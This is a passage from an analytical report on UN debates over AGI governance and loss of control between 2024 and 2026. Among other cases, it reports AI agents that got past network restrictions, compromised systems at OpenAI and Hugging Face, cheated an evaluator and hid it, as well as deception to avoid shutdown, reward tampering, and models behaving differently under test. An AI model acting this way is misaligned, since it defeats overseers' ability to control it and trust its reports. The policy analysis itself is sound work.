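The other eight members were Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley; Lan Xue of Tsinghua University in Beijing; Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor; Renan Araujo of Brazil; Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea; Mariana Todorova of Bulgaria; and José Jaime Villalobos of Costa Rica. They served in their personal capacities, according to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. The nine members came from nine countries, but their views were less varied, and none was a well-known sceptic about loss of control. Todorova chairs the Millennium Project's Bulgarian branch, and Villalobos has led work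 on a draft AI treaty at the Future of Life Institute, so the panel drew partly on the same small group of organisations that had written to the UN in 2023.

The panel presented its report (UNCPGA, 2025) to the former presidents in Bratislava in April 2025. It defined AGI as AI that equals or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, and acknowledged that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. The former presidents had used a narrower definition in Seoul, under which an AGI would also edit its own code and act autonomously. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the same group, Glenn (2026) noted that some people thought early AGI already existed, but put systems that rewrite their own code two to five years away. A treaty on AGI could therefore cover some existing systems or none, depending on which definition its drafters chose.

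The panel's main argument for urgency was that AGI might appear before the end of the decade, while national and international rules would take years to set up, so governments had to start before they were sure. It also thought competing companies and countries were putting speed ahead of safety. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on the futurist David Wood's blog dw2, reproduces the six consequences the panel expected if governments did nothing.

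The panel first warned of irreversibility. It said that some frontier systems already showed deceptive and self-preserving behaviour, and that developers were making systems more autonomous and connecting them to infrastructure. If people lost control of such systems, they might be unable to regain it. The next two dangers were forms of misuse. AGI could help states or armed groups build weapons of mass destruction, and could help criminals attack power grids, banks and hospitals. The fourth was concentration of power, which could cause mass unemployment, undermine democracy and lead to war over who controlled AGI. The fifth was existential risk, including the possibility that an AGI might seek power to carry out its own objectives. Finally, bad governance could deprive humanity of the benefits of AGI, such as cures for disease and faster progress against poverty.

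Only the first and fifth of these directly concern loss of control. The others gave governments with different worries a reason to keep reading, as the Future of Life Institute's development goals had done in 2023, but this time the researchers also stated the main danger openly. Their evidence for it was weaker than their wording. Glenn's slides cite documented deceptive strategies in five models, including OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Those results show that a model can deceive people in some circumstances, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use or whether it could resist a determined effort to shut it down.

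### What the panel asked for

The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four proposals there.

| Proposal | Purpose | Who could start it |
|---|---|---|
| Special session | Debate AGI and the proposals below | A majority of member states, or the Security Council |
| Global AGI Observatory | Track research and give member states early warnings | The General Assembly |
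| Certification system | Identify best practices and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy | Governments, with technical bodies |
| Framework convention | Agree on shared aims, levels of risk and red lines | Governments willing to negotiate |
| Feasibility study | Examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency | The General Assembly |

The observatory was the easiest request to grant. It would have used the work of the UN's planned Scientific Panel, and it resembled the body Apollo Research had proposed a year earlier, except that it left out incident reporting.

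Certification was harder. According to Glenn's slides, certifiers would verify that an AGI was aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive. But the panel wrote that leading developers had "no viable proposal so far for preventing these risks with high confidence". If developers do not know how to make such a system safe, a certifier would struggle to confirm that they had done it. A strict certifier could refuse the certificate, but the panel did not say whether a developer could then go ahead anyway.

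The convention would have provided part of the answer. Under a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and add detailed protocols later, so they can start before settling the hard questions. The panel wanted levels of risk, each with its own response, from common standards and licences to joint research facilities for the riskier kinds of AGI. It also wanted "red lines or tripwires", points at which governments would have to act. In 2026 Glenn's slides included one possible tripwire, which he attributed to the head of Microsoft AI. A system would be shut down when it could improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. That is more specific than the trigger in Mozambique's 2023 proposal, but it comes late, because a system with all four abilities might already be hard to shut down.

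The panel asked only for a study of a possible agency, and accepted that AGI would be far more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

### Why no special session followed

The former presidents sent the report to the sitting president of the Assembly, who could publicise the idea of a special session but could not call one alone. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General convenes a special session at the request of the Security Council or a majority of member states. A single government can ask the Secretary-General to find out whether the others agree. Without a Security Council request, the session needed one government to propose it and at least 96 more to consent.

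The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the panel's report on 28 May and asked readers to send it to their foreign ministries. The Indian broadcaster NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* attributed the report's warning to the United Nations, although no UN member state had approved it.

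Three months later the Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the United Nations said would promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides. Glenn visited New York in September 2025 and wrote the next month, in *Mini Trip Report* (2025), that arrangements were under way to brief member states. He and Todorova also discussed AGI with Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new president. The Millennium Project reported that the former presidents had adopted a declaration naming AGI. Glenn wrote in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (2025) that they discussed the report, UN reform and the choice of the next Secretary-General at a dinner for Baerbock.

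The advocates had access to important people but still lacked a government willing to request a special session. In March 2026, *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) still argued for one, in support of an open letter issued through the Club of Rome, a think tank. That May, Glenn still listed a request from member states among ideas "for discussion". His list also included a draft resolution for a "Committee of the Willing", a smaller group of states that would carry out the feasibility study. This was a sensible retreat, because a small group can begin work without the consent of half the UN.

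### LeCun and Li at the Security Council

The Security Council returned to AI on 19 December 2024, while Glenn's panel was preparing its report. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting, which Security Council Report called a signature event of the US presidency. The briefers were Guterres, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and Stanford University computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. According to the verbatim record, LeCun and Li treated the subject very differently from Yi Zeng, who had warned of extinction the year before.

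LeCun told the Council that there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He said existing systems worked mainly with language, did not understand the physical world, had no persistent memory, could not really reason or plan, and learned new skills more slowly than people or even animals. He thought predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation had proved overblown.

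He said there was "no question" that AI would one day match and surpass human intellect, probably within a decade or two. But he said those systems would be very different from today's, and would do what people asked and "remain under our control". Guardrails, he said, would shape their behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape a person's.

LeCun worried instead that a handful of companies might control the information people receive. He expected AI assistants to become the main way people get knowledge, and said many governments would find it unacceptable for a few firms to run them. He therefore wanted foundation models to be free and open-source, with data centres around the world training them together on material from every culture. He asked for international cooperation to build such a model and for common regulation that would not hinder open-source development.

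This is a serious argument, and many governments share the concern about a few companies controlling information. LeCun also had a stake in it, since Meta was a leading publisher of open models. He said people had downloaded its Llama models 650 million times since mid-2023. Those downloads also weaken his argument that open-source platforms have historically been more secure. Maintainers of ordinary software can publish a correction when someone finds a fault, but a company can't recall a model's published weights, as the researchers at Oxford and New York had reminded the Advisory Body.

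Li spoke mostly about who should pay for AI research and who should benefit from it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (Li, 2024), her own text of the briefing, describes a career of more than 25 years in AI. She told the Council that a few very large companies and countries dominated innovation because training required so much data and computing power. She asked governments to invest in AI as well as regulate it, and pointed to an American pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers and government data.

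Li mainly proposed a multilateral research institute, a network of centres that would pool countries' resources and set norms for responsible development. She named bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as risks, but said researchers still had much to learn about their scale. She wanted a global research agenda to fill those gaps before governments designed specific measures. She supported safety standards but did not mention loss of control.

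The two briefers disagreed on some points. LeCun played down disinformation, which Li counted among the known risks. He stressed freedom for open-source developers, while she wanted a larger public sector. Neither asked for a decision that only the Council could take, since governments could set up Li's institute or fund LeCun's shared model without the Council.

South Korea's delegate, Hwang, said that future threats could come from people abusing AI and "also from AI being out of human control", and called for cooperation across borders. The briefers had dismissed or left out the danger of losing control. Mozambique and Ecuador, which had raised loss of control in 2023, now put it differently. Mozambique asked for binding rules on AI in armed conflict and didn't mention its conditional treaty, while Ecuador spoke of "uncontrolled development", meaning development without enough regulation.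 Guterres's demand for human control was mainly about weapons.

Blinken said the Council would have to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". Russia's ambassador again replied that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI, though he agreed that people must not let the technology dominate them.

### Bengio and Choi at the Security Council

South Korea brought AI back to the Council on 24 September 2025, during its presidency, and invited Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi. Like Zeng, who briefed the Council in 2023, Bengio considered loss of control a serious danger. He had put his name to the AGI report that spring, and in the week of the meeting he was also among the signatories of a public call for limits on AI.

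Choi was more concerned that too few companies and countries were shaping AI. She asked governments to invest in alternatives to ever-larger models, including smaller systems that more countries could afford. She also pointed out that leading models work less well in many languages other than English.

Newsday reported that leaders and diplomats urged caution about the harm AI could do "in nefarious hands" and about its military use, the two subjects that had dominated in 2023. The American position had changed since Blinken's speech. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The Council has not adopted a text on AI as a result of either meeting.

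### How far the scientists contradicted one another

LeCun and Bengio agreed on more than their reputations suggest. Both expected AI to surpass people, and their dates were not far apart. The AGI panel thought AGI might arrive by 2030, and LeCun spoke of one or two decades. The two men could also both have been right about the AI of 2024, since a system can deceive a tester without being able to threaten humanity.

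They disagreed about control. LeCun was confident that guardrails would work, while Bengio's panel wrote that developers had no reliable way to make them work. The best argument for LeCun is that future systems will have a different design, so we may learn little about them from faults in today's language models. But if those systems haven't been built, their guardrails can't have been tested, which makes his own forecast uncertain too. He also didn't tell the Council how the guardrails would work. His description of current AI looks less accurate now, because within two years OpenAI's agents were getting round network restrictions, which takes some ability to plan.

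Li and Choi had other priorities, though they did not deny that people might lose control of AI. Some of their priorities fit well with Bengio's. His panel also listed concentration of power as a danger, and its joint research facilities could have been part of Li's institute. The two sides' priorities fit less well on timing and access. Li wanted research before targeted rules, but the panel thought that waiting for better evidence could leave governments too little time. Choi's smaller, cheaper models would help poorer countries, but if they became powerful enough, they would also give a licensing authority many more developers to watch.

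Company interests do not explain all the scepticism. According to Glenn's slides of May 2026, Bengio said that most members of the UN's new Scientific Panel, which he co-chairs, worried much more about current harms, inequality and human rights, and that some resisted discussing the more hypothetical dangers. He said the resistance came partly from members with ties to industry and partly from "ordinary academics".

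### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, two days before Bengio briefed the Council, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. The lead organisers came from the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The call's single request is that governments reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

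A red line is a ban on something considered too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The signatories wrote that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and make engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations more likely. They added that some advanced systems had already behaved deceptively while developers were giving them more autonomy, and that many experts expected meaningful human control to become harder in the coming years. They wanted the red lines to be clear and verifiable, and to apply to every provider of advanced AI.

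More than 200 prominent people signed at the start. By July 2026 there were over 300, along with more than 90 organisations, 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers. They included Bengio, Russell, Lan Xue and Zeng; Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the General Assembly. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* noted that some signatories worked or had worked for AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Baidu. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed. The group was much broader than Glenn's panel and included Chinese as well as Western scientists.

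The call attracted so many people partly because it left open the hardest question, which was what the red lines should be. The organisers said they did not endorse any specific red line and that scientists and diplomats would have to define them. Their examples fell into two groups. Bans on uses would cover machine control of nuclear launches, social scoring, and AI that poses as a human, while bans on behaviours would cover what a system itself can do, such as cyberattacks by autonomous agents on critical infrastructure.

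The organisers could point to precedents for the first group. China and the United States had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had opposed social scoring and mass surveillance. But the nuclear statement does not provide for inspectors and the UNESCO text is not binding, so neither is a model for "robust enforcement". Bans on behaviours are even harder to enforce, because someone has to test for a dangerous ability before the system uses it. The organisers' example concerns the "uncontrolled release" of agents for cyberattacks, which might not have covered the OpenAI agents of 2026 that compromised other systems during tests and training.

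Only governments could grant the request. Any UN member state could have proposed a General Assembly resolution on red lines, but it would not have been binding, and enforceable limits would probably need a treaty. The deadline left fifteen months for this, and Glenn had warned in 2023 that a treaty on AGI could take ten or twenty years. The organisers presumably chose an early date to create pressure, and by then a looser political agreement was conceivable.

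The UN's new bodies could not have met the deadline, because the first Global Dialogue did not have to produce an agreed text and the second comes too late. The call's organisers were still collecting signatures in July 2026. By then two signatories, Bengio and Maria Ressa, were co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, and they presented its first report at a United Nations briefing that month. The Panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, so as co-chairs they could describe the danger to governments but could not recommend the red lines they had endorsed.

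## Submissions to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a few days after the Scientific Panel published its first report. Its co-chairs were ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. On 18 March they wrote to stakeholders asking for priorities and proposals, according to South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the deadline as 30 April, although some respondents dated their papers in May. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a machine-made transcript of the opening session, puts written contributions at about 1,600. The Compact consultation of 2023 had drawn fewer than 180 papers.

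The online form had ten boxes of up to 300 words each. Respondents first described the outcomes that would make the Dialogue a success. They then chose up to four priorities from the seven subjects in resolution 79/325 and explained their choice. Three of the remaining boxes were about who should take part and in what format. As in the Advisory Body's 2024 consultation, there was no question about which risks were most serious. A respondent worried about loss of control could raise it under "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" or in a box for issues outside the seven subjects.

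### Four responses

Four published responses differ in how they treat the danger. They came from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank; the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB); the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), a research centre in Delhi, writing with the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups; and Joanna Bryson, who had also answered in 2024. The table shows the priorities they chose.

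| Subject | CFG | IHRB | CCG and GNI | Bryson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capacity-building | No | No | Yes | No |
| Social, economic and cultural implications | No | No | No | Yes |
| Interoperability of governance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency, accountability and human oversight | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
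| Open-source software, data and models | No | No | No | No |

CFG and IHRB chose the same four subjects for quite different reasons, so the co-chairs could count the choices and still learn little about what respondents feared.

CFG's *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* came closest to discussing loss of control, although it does not contain the phrase. CFG thought one problem was common to both the conflict between technology companies and states and the rivalry between the United States and China. This was the "ungoverned transfer of autonomy" from people to systems that are opaque, unaccountable and hard to reverse. The Scientific Panel's definition of loss of control concerns whether people can still direct or stop a system, whereas CFG asked how much autonomy they had already handed over and whether any law covered the transfer.

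CFG wanted each government to report every year on its "autonomy gap", the difference between the autonomy the law allows a system and the autonomy the system exercises in use. It said this gap was measurable and cited its own Enforcement Tracker as proof. But the tracker records public enforcement actions under European digital laws, not how independently a system acts, and CFG proposed no unit or test for that.

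CFG also wanted frontier developers to hand over data on their systems' autonomy and capabilities, much as companies file financial reports, and wanted UN reporting connected to the tests that Britain's AI Security Institute runs before models are released. Chips would keep tamper-evident records of training runs for neutral verifiers to check, a scheme CFG compared with nuclear inspections. Since great powers would not agree on universal rules in time, CFG suggested that other countries move ahead through General Assembly resolutions. That would work for shared standards, but a resolution cannot oblige chipmakers such as Nvidia to redesign their chips, so the chip scheme would need the support of the few governments with authority over them.

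IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) mentions loss of control once, alongside accidents and malicious use, as a way AI could cause large-scale harm, but does not explain how this might happen. It mainly argues that companies have responsibilities they cannot meet through self-regulation. It asks for binding rules on pre-deployment risk disclosure, independent auditing and red-teaming, and for agreement on when companies should pause a deployment or governments should prohibit it.

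The last request went further than earlier calls for testing, which had not said what should follow a failed test. IHRB also asked what leverage governments would have over a company that refused to take part, but offered no answer. It acknowledged that the field lacked widely accepted, independent methods for checking whether systems meet standards for safety, fairness and rights. The lack of such methods would also limit IHRB's audits. Apollo Research had warned the UN of much the same weakness two years earlier.

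CCG and GNI asked the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. Their examples of frontier risk are forms of misuse, so the request does not clearly reject work on loss of control. They were concerned that technology firms, most of them in rich countries, ignore what happens to people elsewhere, including the workers who label training data. They wanted the Scientific Panel's work to lead to a clear classification of AI risks, and suggested building on one that the UN human rights office published in 2023.

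Bryson, in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat", but her first request was for human accountability for AI and human control of it. She wrote that AI must express its operators' intentions, so that others can hold them to account for what they do with it. An aligned system, as safety researchers use the term, would meet much of that requirement. Bryson and these researchers disagree mainly about whether a careful company can always build one. That summer, OpenAI's agents got round network restrictions, which their operators had not intended.

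Bryson also argued against centralised governance, because industry can capture a single regulator more easily than many. This is a fair objection to a world AI agency, but it applies less to common tests, which many separate regulators could use.

### Red lines and other requests

Other respondents gave the term "red lines" a different meaning. Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists agreed definitions of "AI red lines" as a critical outcome, citing human rights, democracy and the well-being of society. Just before the session, Global Partners Digital (2026) named several red lines: biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems designed to manipulate people. These are all uses that an operator chooses, whereas the Global Call for AI Red Lines had also suggested limits on what a system can do by itself. An agreement that covered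 only prohibited uses would omit those limits.

Some requests had little to do with safety. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for recognition of "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental negotiations under which richer countries carry more of the burden. CCIA (2026), the computer industry association, wanted companies to take part on an equal footing with governments. OECD (2026) stressed compatibility between countries' rules.

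In January 2026, before the consultation, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) outlined a more ambitious plan, a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework" with common methods for testing the most capable models. The framework would have been one annex to a road map agreed through the Dialogue. The Assembly had not asked the first session for an agreed text, so governments would have had to go further than their mandate required to carry out the plan.

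### The Future of Life Institute's fact sheet

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also prepared a briefing for delegations, the *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, dated 26 June 2026. It is arranged under the co-chairs' four themes, with the frontier material first. It cites the evaluator METR for at least 44 documented cases of AI agents acting against a user's intention. In 25 of them the agent used deception to hide that it had overreached, and in five its actions could have fooled the user even on closer review. FLI did not say how many tasks agents had carried out in total, so the figures show that this behaviour occurs but not how often.

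FLI also told delegates that by May 2026 AI agents could complete software tasks that would take a human programmer almost 17 hours, with a 50% success rate. Two years earlier, they could do so only for tasks of about ten minutes. As an example of AI being used to train more advanced AI, FLI reported that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code produced at the company.

One item was especially relevant to governments without AI developers of their own. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it was good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later released a version with safeguards, which several companies reported they could bypass. On 12 June the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access, and Anthropic had to take the model offline for users everywhere.

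The 44 cases in the fact sheet were much stronger evidence than FLI had offered in its 2023 submission. But unlike that submission, the fact sheet contains no proposals for delegates to take up, and its introduction ends by looking forward to "Member States' leadership".

### Frontier risk in Geneva

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants.

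The co-chairs had grouped the Assembly's seven subjects into four clusters, which the United Nations published on the Dialogue's website. One cluster combined safe, secure and trustworthy AI with the interoperability of national rules. That pairing shaped the debate on safety, which lasted just under three hours on the second day. Judging by the machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, the questions to the first panel were about shared frameworks, the costs of fragmented rules, and building interoperability in from the start. The second panel discussed the evidence and tools that countries would have to share. The organisers did not ask about the danger of an uncontrollable system, though speakers could raise it.

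Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-chair of the safety discussion, noted that Guterres had called the day before for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. She proposed independent evaluation and more disclosure by companies. For the most severe risks, and for vulnerable groups such as children, she wanted precautionary action on the advice of independent experts.

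Among governments, Britain and France spoke most directly about advanced models. The British minister, Seema Malhotra, said that the AI Security Institute tests safeguards and assesses risks, and that similar institutes in other countries were building a "shared understanding of frontier AI risks". Britain was chairing the institutes' international network. The practical work she described was taking place outside the UN, as it had in 2023 and 2024.

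France's delegate noted that companies were already withdrawing models they considered too dangerous to give to anyone. France asked governments to work together on the independent evaluation of models before release, and wanted UN organisations to have a prominent role in writing common safety and security standards.

Costa Rica, which co-chaired the discussion, was the most specific about autonomous agents. It wanted them to have a verifiable identity, a traceable record of who delegated their tasks, and permissions that people could effectively revoke. This would help contain an agent that goes wrong, provided the agent cannot bypass the permission system. Brazil's demand that humans "retain final control" was about decisions supported or affected by AI, such as those on jobs, credit and public services.

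The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, made one of the plainest references to misaligned agents. Its speaker cited the Scientific Panel's warning that nothing guarantees autonomous agents will follow instructions, and concluded that designers must build in oversight from the beginning. The agency was thinking of automated customs checks, where one system's mistake affects everyone further down the chain.

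Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, objected to the emphasis on extreme outcomes. He said the instinct in discussions of safety was "to reach for catastrophic risk", while the most widespread harm was already coming from faked images and from people dismissing real events as fake. He asked the co-chairs to treat the resulting loss of trust as a systemic risk in its own right.

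### Measures that both sides wanted

Gregory also wanted third parties, rather than developers, to verify that systems are trustworthy. Safety organisations had been asking the UN for this since 2023. People who disagreed about the risk of catastrophe asked for several nearly identical measures.

| Measure | Safety and long-term organisations | Human rights groups, 2026 | Governments in Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
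| Incident reporting | Simon Institute (2023), Apollo Research (2024) | IHRB, CCG and GNI | Costa Rica, Latvia |
| Independent auditing or testing | Future of Life Institute's joint paper (2023), CFG (2026) | IHRB, CCG and GNI | Brazil, Latvia |
| Checks before release | Future of Life Institute's joint paper (2023), CFG (2026) | IHRB | France |

The adviser from the United Arab Emirates gave a practical reason for the first measure. Different organisations track AI failures separately and voluntarily, and no law requires anyone to report them. If a system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere may not learn of it before the same failure happens there. This argument applies both to a biased hospital system and to an agent that escapes its restrictions.

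The human rights groups are valuable allies because they are numerous and well organised. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) listed 25 members in its response, among them CCG, GNI, Global Partners Digital and WITNESS. Safety organisations could work with these groups on incident reporting without first persuading them that AI might cause human extinction.

The two sides would still have to agree on what to report and what to test, since audits for discrimination and tests for deception can each miss what the other would find. CCG and GNI wanted human rights impact assessments in particular. A shared scheme would help against loss of control only if it covered near misses during training and testing, when there may be no victim to complain.

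### The co-chairs' summary

These measures did not make it into the headline conclusions. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity;
- divides in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can benefit;
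- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout a system's life;
- no government or company can govern AI alone, so countries need closer cooperation and interoperable approaches.

None of the four mentions frontier systems, loss of control, incident reporting or independent testing. A whole cluster had been called "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but the list included little from it except interoperability. Only some of the governments had asked for each measure, so there may have been too little agreement to count as convergence. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) concluded in September that governments and companies still disagreed about the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them.

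Finlay (2026) kept pressing the issue in the media with *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, which argued that the risks had arrived and that a road map for dealing with them already existed. The second Dialogue, which the United Nations' *SAVE THE DATE* announces for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, is the next chance to turn such a road map into common priorities. Its co-chairs are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, which raised loss of control in the Security Council in December 2024.

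## The UN Scientific Panel's findings on loss of control, 2026

Most of the people who warned the UN about loss of control between 2023 and 2025 were outsiders who briefed it, campaigned or filled in a form. In 2026 the Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly had created and appointed, gave much the same warning in a preliminary report on 1 July and a thematic brief on 21 September. When the Panel launched the report, Secretary-General Guterres said "We can no longer say we did not know" and told governments not to wait (UN News, 2026). The warning committed no government to anything, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN.

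### Alignment in the July report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered alignment in section 3.4 of the report, alongside cyberattacks and the environmental costs of AI. It said the main alignment risks include bias, sycophancy, loss of control and deception that the AI itself initiates. It also said that alignment failures and security weaknesses compound each other. For example, an agent that tends to ignore its restrictions can do more damage on a poorly secured network.

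On loss of control, the Panel stated most firmly that nobody has solved the problem of ensuring that AI agents behave as intended, do not deceive their evaluators, and remain controllable as they become more capable. It suggested that rapid international action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom among companies and countries. The Future of Life Institute and the Simon Institute had both warned the UN of such a race in 2023.

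The Panel explained little of this in Section 3.4 but gave its reasons elsewhere in the report. It wrote that some models may recognise when they are being tested. Such a model could hide a dangerous ability, so a good test result would prove little. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose most of the data that governments see, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the Panel thought it would make loss of control more likely.

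The Panel's evidence was sometimes weaker than its wording. To support its statement that AI models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down, the Panel cited a survey of AI deception that Park and colleagues published in 2024, too early to cover the agents of 2026. The executive summary says that AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown "in laboratory settings". Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, left out that qualification when it opened its story by reporting that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down.

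The Panel also listed examples of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, and non-state groups using AI to make biological weapons. The list did not include loss of control but should have, since less than three months later the Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe case was.

The Panel's most awkward finding for governments may be what it called the "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it they may be too late to act. Mozambique had proposed in 2023 that states negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. The Panel could now assess such evidence for the UN, but it was also warning governments about the risk of waiting for it.

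### The incident and the September brief

The brief examined an incident from May to July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face during cybersecurity training and tests. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period investigators examined.

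The Panel based its brief on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the evaluator METR, and wider research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had noted beforehand that METR would conduct a short review of specific questions, not a full search for the root cause. The Panel therefore had better evidence about what the agents did than about why they did it.

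The word "reliably" matters in the definition of loss of control used by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, because stopping a system once does not show that someone could stop it every time. On its website, the Panel ranked the OpenAI incident among the clearest real-world warnings so far of one way people could lose control of AI, but it did not declare that OpenAI had lost control in this sense.

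In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio found all three conditions for loss of control in the incident:

- a misaligned goal: the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, which OpenAI had not intended;
- the capability to pursue the goal: they were skilled enough to get past their restrictions;
- an environment that allows it: the restrictions were too weak to hold them.

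The Panel attributed the first condition, misalignment, to how developers train agents. Besides reward hacking, it described reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that sets its score. It added that greater capability, the second condition, can help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal what it is doing, which can make misalignment harder to detect.

Bengio said the three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". That description fits the damage, since Hugging Face is a separate company with its own users, but it fits the agents less well because OpenAI was still training and testing them.

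The Panel concluded that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control such systems, especially more capable ones. It saw poor security as an immediate problem. It saw a graver problem in how developers train agents, which can give them goals nobody chose. Agents may then pursue those goals by deliberately breaking safety rules and hiding the evidence. If agents can understand a safeguard and plan around it, stronger versions of the same safeguard may not help. The Panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders.

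The Panel did not predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing, and wrote that no reliable estimate exists for outcomes such as human extinction. It acknowledged that some experts find these outcomes plausible and others think them highly unlikely, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This reasoning is sound, though it gives governments little help in deciding how much to spend on the problem.

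### Safeguards from other fields

The Panel may not prescribe policy, so it offered options instead of recommendations. "We are not starting from zero," said Qinghua Lu, a member who works on AI engineering and safety. She pointed to three practices used in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity to manage dangerous systems: incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards.

The case for incident reporting is that no single organisation or country sees enough AI failures to identify every pattern. When airlines report near misses, others can correct the same fault before it causes a crash. The Simon Institute and Apollo Research had already asked the UN for an AI incident reporting scheme. Independent scrutiny means someone other than the maker checks the product, as medicines regulators do. Layered safeguards, or defence in depth, are several barriers arranged so that no single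 failure causes a disaster.

Lu warned that these practices may not be enough as agents become more autonomous and harder to monitor. She wanted "system-level assurance" that covers both the AI and the system around it. The Panel had written in July that AI models may behave differently when an inspector is present, which an aircraft engine does not do. A regulator who copied aviation's inspections without allowing for this could certify an unsafe agent.

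### Misalignment or corporate misconduct

The fullest criticism of the brief came from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, published on the website Tech Policy Press. They asked why the Panel had chosen this incident for its first brief, and why it had treated the incident as a problem of AI agents. They thought the Panel had presumed that agents had created a new kind of risk, and had set aside the more ordinary explanation that a company had neglected secure design and oversight and had incentives to do so.

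The Panel could have chosen another subject. In July it had named the environment, child safety, governance instruments, and AI in fields such as space, law and finance as possible subjects for briefs. But the list was open to additions, and the United Nations describes the Panel as "an early-warning system and evidence engine", so a new kind of incident involving two companies was a reasonable subject. The Panel released the brief when it would attract attention, in time for world leaders to use it in their speeches to the General Assembly.

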